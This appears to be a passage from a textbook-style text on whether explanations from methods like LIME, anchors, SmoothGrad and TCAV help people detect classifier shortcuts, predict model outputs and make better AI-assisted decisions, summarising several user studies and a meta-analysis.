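Fidelity and stability scores don't involve people, so they don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone. Researchers have tested this by giving people a task, such as spotting a faulty classifier or predicting a classifier's next output, and comparing their results with and without explanations. The benefit varies greatly by task.

### Spotting a shortcut

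For the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on features from the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

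Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning looked at ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

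No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look. The shortcut was also easy to find. Snow is visible and fits into image patches, and 12 students had already guessed it, among other things.

A student who sees the snow highlighted may conclude that those patches raised the "wolf" score for this photograph. To find out whether the classifier relies on snow in general, the student would have to paste snow behind huskies that it classifies correctly and run the classifier on the edited photographs.

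### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people don't know which shortcut to look for. They trained networks on hand and knee X-rays and on dog photographs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

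To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

Adebayo and colleagues then explained both kinds of network with four gradient-based methods. An ideal map for a faulty network would highlight only the cue. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maps' similarity to this ideal was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tagged hand X-rays, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background.

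The methods also gave false alarms. When a network that ignored the tag processed a tagged image, the maps still scored between 0.41 and 0.81 against a map of the tag alone. This agrees with the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which the explanations reflected what was in the picture more than what the network had learned.

In the human part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, judged classifiers of dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: SmoothGrad maps, a list of the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen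 to test. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't know the cue. The medians show a slight benefit even then, since uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a 3 instead of a 4. But a 3 indicates hesitation, which wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from using the model. The study did not include LIME, so it doesn't directly contradict the husky experiment. It does suggest that the husky experiment went well because the snow was easy to see in the photographs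 and many students already had it in mind.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its test compares explanations of models that have learned a shortcut with those of models that have not. If the explanations differ, they contain some trace of the shortcut, though not necessarily one that a person would notice. Someone inspecting a hospital's X-ray model also usually has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

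An explanation with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that a model is sound. For example, a classifier may rely on a tag that appears in only some X-rays, and an explanation of its prediction for an X-ray without the tag can't highlight it. Even when an explanation does highlight the tag, the classifier may not rely on it. Adding the tag to other X-rays and counting how many predictions change would settle this with a few dozen queries.

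### Which explanations to look at

Someone who wants to judge a whole model has to look at more than one explanation, and rarely has time for hundreds. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure to LIME called submodular pick, which selects a small number B of explanations that overlap as little as possible:

1. Explain every instance in a sample. Let W_ij be the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of instance i.
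2. Give each feature an overall importance, I_j = √(W_1j + … + W_nj), where n is the number of instances.
3. Define the coverage of a set of explanations as the sum of I_j over all features that appear in at least one of them.
4. Start with an empty set and keep adding the explanation that raises the coverage most, until there are B.

Suppose there are four documents, and all weights are 1. The explanation of document A contains "posting" and "host", that of B contains "posting", "host" and "re", that of C contains "God" and "church", and that of D contains only "posting". "Posting" appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3 ≈ 1.73. "Host" appears in two, so its importance is √2 ≈ 1.41, and the other words have an importance of 1 each. Document B has the highest coverage, 4.15, so it is picked first. A and D would then add nothing to the coverage, while C would add 2, so C is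 picked second. With a budget of two documents, the user sees B and C.

The name comes from the coverage function, which is submodular. This means that adding an explanation to a large set never increases coverage by more than adding it to a smaller part of that set would. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, but for submodular functions, step 4 always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

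The procedure counts a feature as covered even if its weight in the selected explanation is tiny. It also has to explain every instance in the sample before selecting any, which takes up to 50 minutes for 1,000 documents at three seconds each. Ribeiro and colleagues did not apply it to images, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another.

"Why Should I Trust You?" first tested submodular pick, a method for choosing which LIME explanations to show, with simulated users who had to choose the better of two random forests. The forests were almost equally accurate on the validation data, but one relied more on artificial features that would not help on the test data. The simulated users identified the better forest more often with submodular pick than with randomly selected explanations, especially when they saw only a few.

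### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

The experiments with human subjects used posts from two newsgroups, one on Christianity and one on atheism. A support vector machine trained on these posts classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

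The test posts have the same headers, so test accuracy couldn't reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was only 57.3%, little better than guessing. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words by hand, scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

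Participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged which classifier would do better in the real world. They knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents with up to six highlighted words per classifier. The experiment had four versions with 100 people each, one for every combination of explanation method (LIME or removing words one at a time) and way of choosing documents (submodular pick or random selection).

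People were good at choosing the better classifier in all four versions. They did better with LIME than with the other method, and much better with submodular pick than with random documents. Anyone who relied on test accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. But every participant saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the documents and predictions alone.

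In the next experiment, people repaired the worse classifier. Ten participants each looked at ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it separately without each person's marked words, which gave ten new classifiers, and showed each of these to five new people. After a third round there were 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved over the rounds, although the participants didn't know that these pages existed. A chain of three people took less than 11 minutes in total and removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick, or 157 with random selection.

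This worked because general knowledge is enough to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Removing features this way would be riskier for a medical model, because a doctor might remove a useful suppressor, such as age in the blood pressure example. A highlighted word that looks irrelevant is a good reason to retrain the model without it. Accuracy on data from another source, like the web pages, then shows whether the new model is better.

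### Predicting what the model will do next

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. The students first looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new people. They did this again after seeing one explanation and after seeing two. Each student used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other, and could answer "I don't know". The table shows how often they answered and what percentage of those answers were correct:

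| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: correct | Rearrest: answered | Rearrest: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 83.1 |
| One from LIME | 89.2 | 68.3 | 55.4 | 98.1 |
| One anchor | 43.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 97.8 |
| Two from LIME | 78.5 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Two anchors | 62.3 | 87.4 | 45.4 | 95.8 |

Anchors mostly helped students recognize when not to answer. After seeing one anchor for the income model, students answered fewer than half of the questions, all correctly. After one LIME explanation, they answered twice as many and got more right overall, but also got many wrong. LIME was clearly better in one case, after a single explanation of the rearrest model, when students were as precise as with an anchor and answered more than twice as often. Only about 13 students saw each combination, so a few individuals could shift these figures considerably.

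The same students also predicted a system's answers to questions about two photographs. For the first photograph, LIME made them more confident but not more accurate. It raised the share of questions they answered from 39.8% to 71.5%, while the share of those answers that were correct fell from 61.5% to 57.5%. With an anchor, they answered 31.9% of the questions and were right 93.0% of the time. Anchors were also faster to use, at 13 seconds per income prediction compared with 28.5 for LIME.

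In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran a stricter test with 32 undergraduates. Participants had to answer every question, so a method could not gain from rules that cover only a few cases. The model was right on half of the inputs, so guessing the true label did not help. Participants also predicted the model's output on the same inputs before and after seeing explanations, which isolated the effect of the explanations.

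Participants did two kinds of task, with census records and sentences from film reviews as inputs. In the forward task, they studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. In the counterfactual task, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input.

LIME improved accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8. On the film reviews, it improved accuracy by 1.0 point, with a margin of 9.6. Anchors improved accuracy by 5.0 points on the records and 1.7 on the reviews, both within the margin of error. Showing LIME, anchors and two other kinds of explanation together improved accuracy by 0.3 points on the records and 3.8 on the reviews, also within the margin.

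Hase and Bansal treat LIME's result on the records as clear evidence. It had a p-value of 0.014, but it was the best of ten combinations of method and data. If no method had any effect, at least one of ten independent tests would still produce a p-value that low about 13% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it needs repeating. The weak result for anchors doesn't contradict the earlier study, because participants in that study could decline to answer when the rule didn't apply, and participants in this one couldn't.

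In one case, the explanations gave people little basis for predicting how the model would rate an edited sentence. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated the sentence as negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". The anchor was "bittersweet", so it no longer applied after the edit. LIME gave every word a weight below 0.04, on top of an intercept of 0.91, so its weights gave no reason to expect the three changes to flip the prediction. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

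Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. For the film reviews, an increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a similar finding from an experiment in which people preferred and trusted an interface that led to worse results than the alternative. Asking users whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to test it.

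If "funny" has a large positive weight in one review, a reader may expect the model to be sensitive to the word in very similar sentences. For a sentence that differs in several words, it is safer to run the model on it, which takes one query and gives the actual prediction.

### Making decisions with a model's help

In many uses, the model only advises and a person makes the decision. Ideally, an explanation would show when the advice is wrong. Earlier studies had found that people decide better with explained advice than alone, but Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, criticized these comparisons because the models were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's explained advice 74.6%. When the model is that much better, anything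 that makes people agree with it more often raises their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 in each condition. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that supported the model's prediction. For the test questions, the researchers wrote short justifications themselves.

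On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain in the other two tasks either, and highlights chosen by a person instead of LIME did no better.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the prediction made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The model classified 42 of the 50 reviews correctly and 8 incorrectly. If explanations make people accept correct advice 1 percentage point more often and wrong advice 5 points more often, the gain and the loss almost cancel out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest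 that most people could see those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the model less.

The researchers also tried showing evidence for both labels whenever the model was unsure. This made people agree with doubtful predictions less often, but it didn't significantly improve their decisions. A person who doubts the model still has to find the right answer.

Recent work largely confirms these results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks. Advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without an explanation (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the beer experiment, where people's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points, an improvement of 0.09 standard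 deviations would be about half a percentage point.

Even this may be too high. The average gain was 0.28 in the studies most at risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Lists of feature weights did slightly better (0.11) than explanations that use similar examples (0.07) or changes to the input (−0.02), but these differences were not significant. Haag left out studies in which people predict the model's output, so these averages cannot confirm or overturn the results on anchors and LIME in that task.

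*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes earlier findings on lists of features as contradictory. In one of the earlier studies, on income prediction, such lists tended to make people rely more on wrong predictions. Explanations written by language models can have the same effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), these explanations made people follow the AI more often, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change.

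People can also rely on a model too little, and explanations don't necessarily correct that either. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants working alone answered 37.0% of a set of hard questions correctly. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to 49.8%, and adding an explanation left it at 48.8%, although participants' confidence had grown. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting every answer.

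Bansal and colleagues show a book review that a model wrongly rated as positive with 62.7% confidence. The review opens with praise and ends with criticism, and someone who sees only the praise highlighted may stop reading there. If LIME highlights the opening, the reader may conclude that those words pushed the score towards "positive". Deleting them and querying the model again would show whether the prediction depended on them. The reader still has to read to the end to find out whether the reviewer liked the book.
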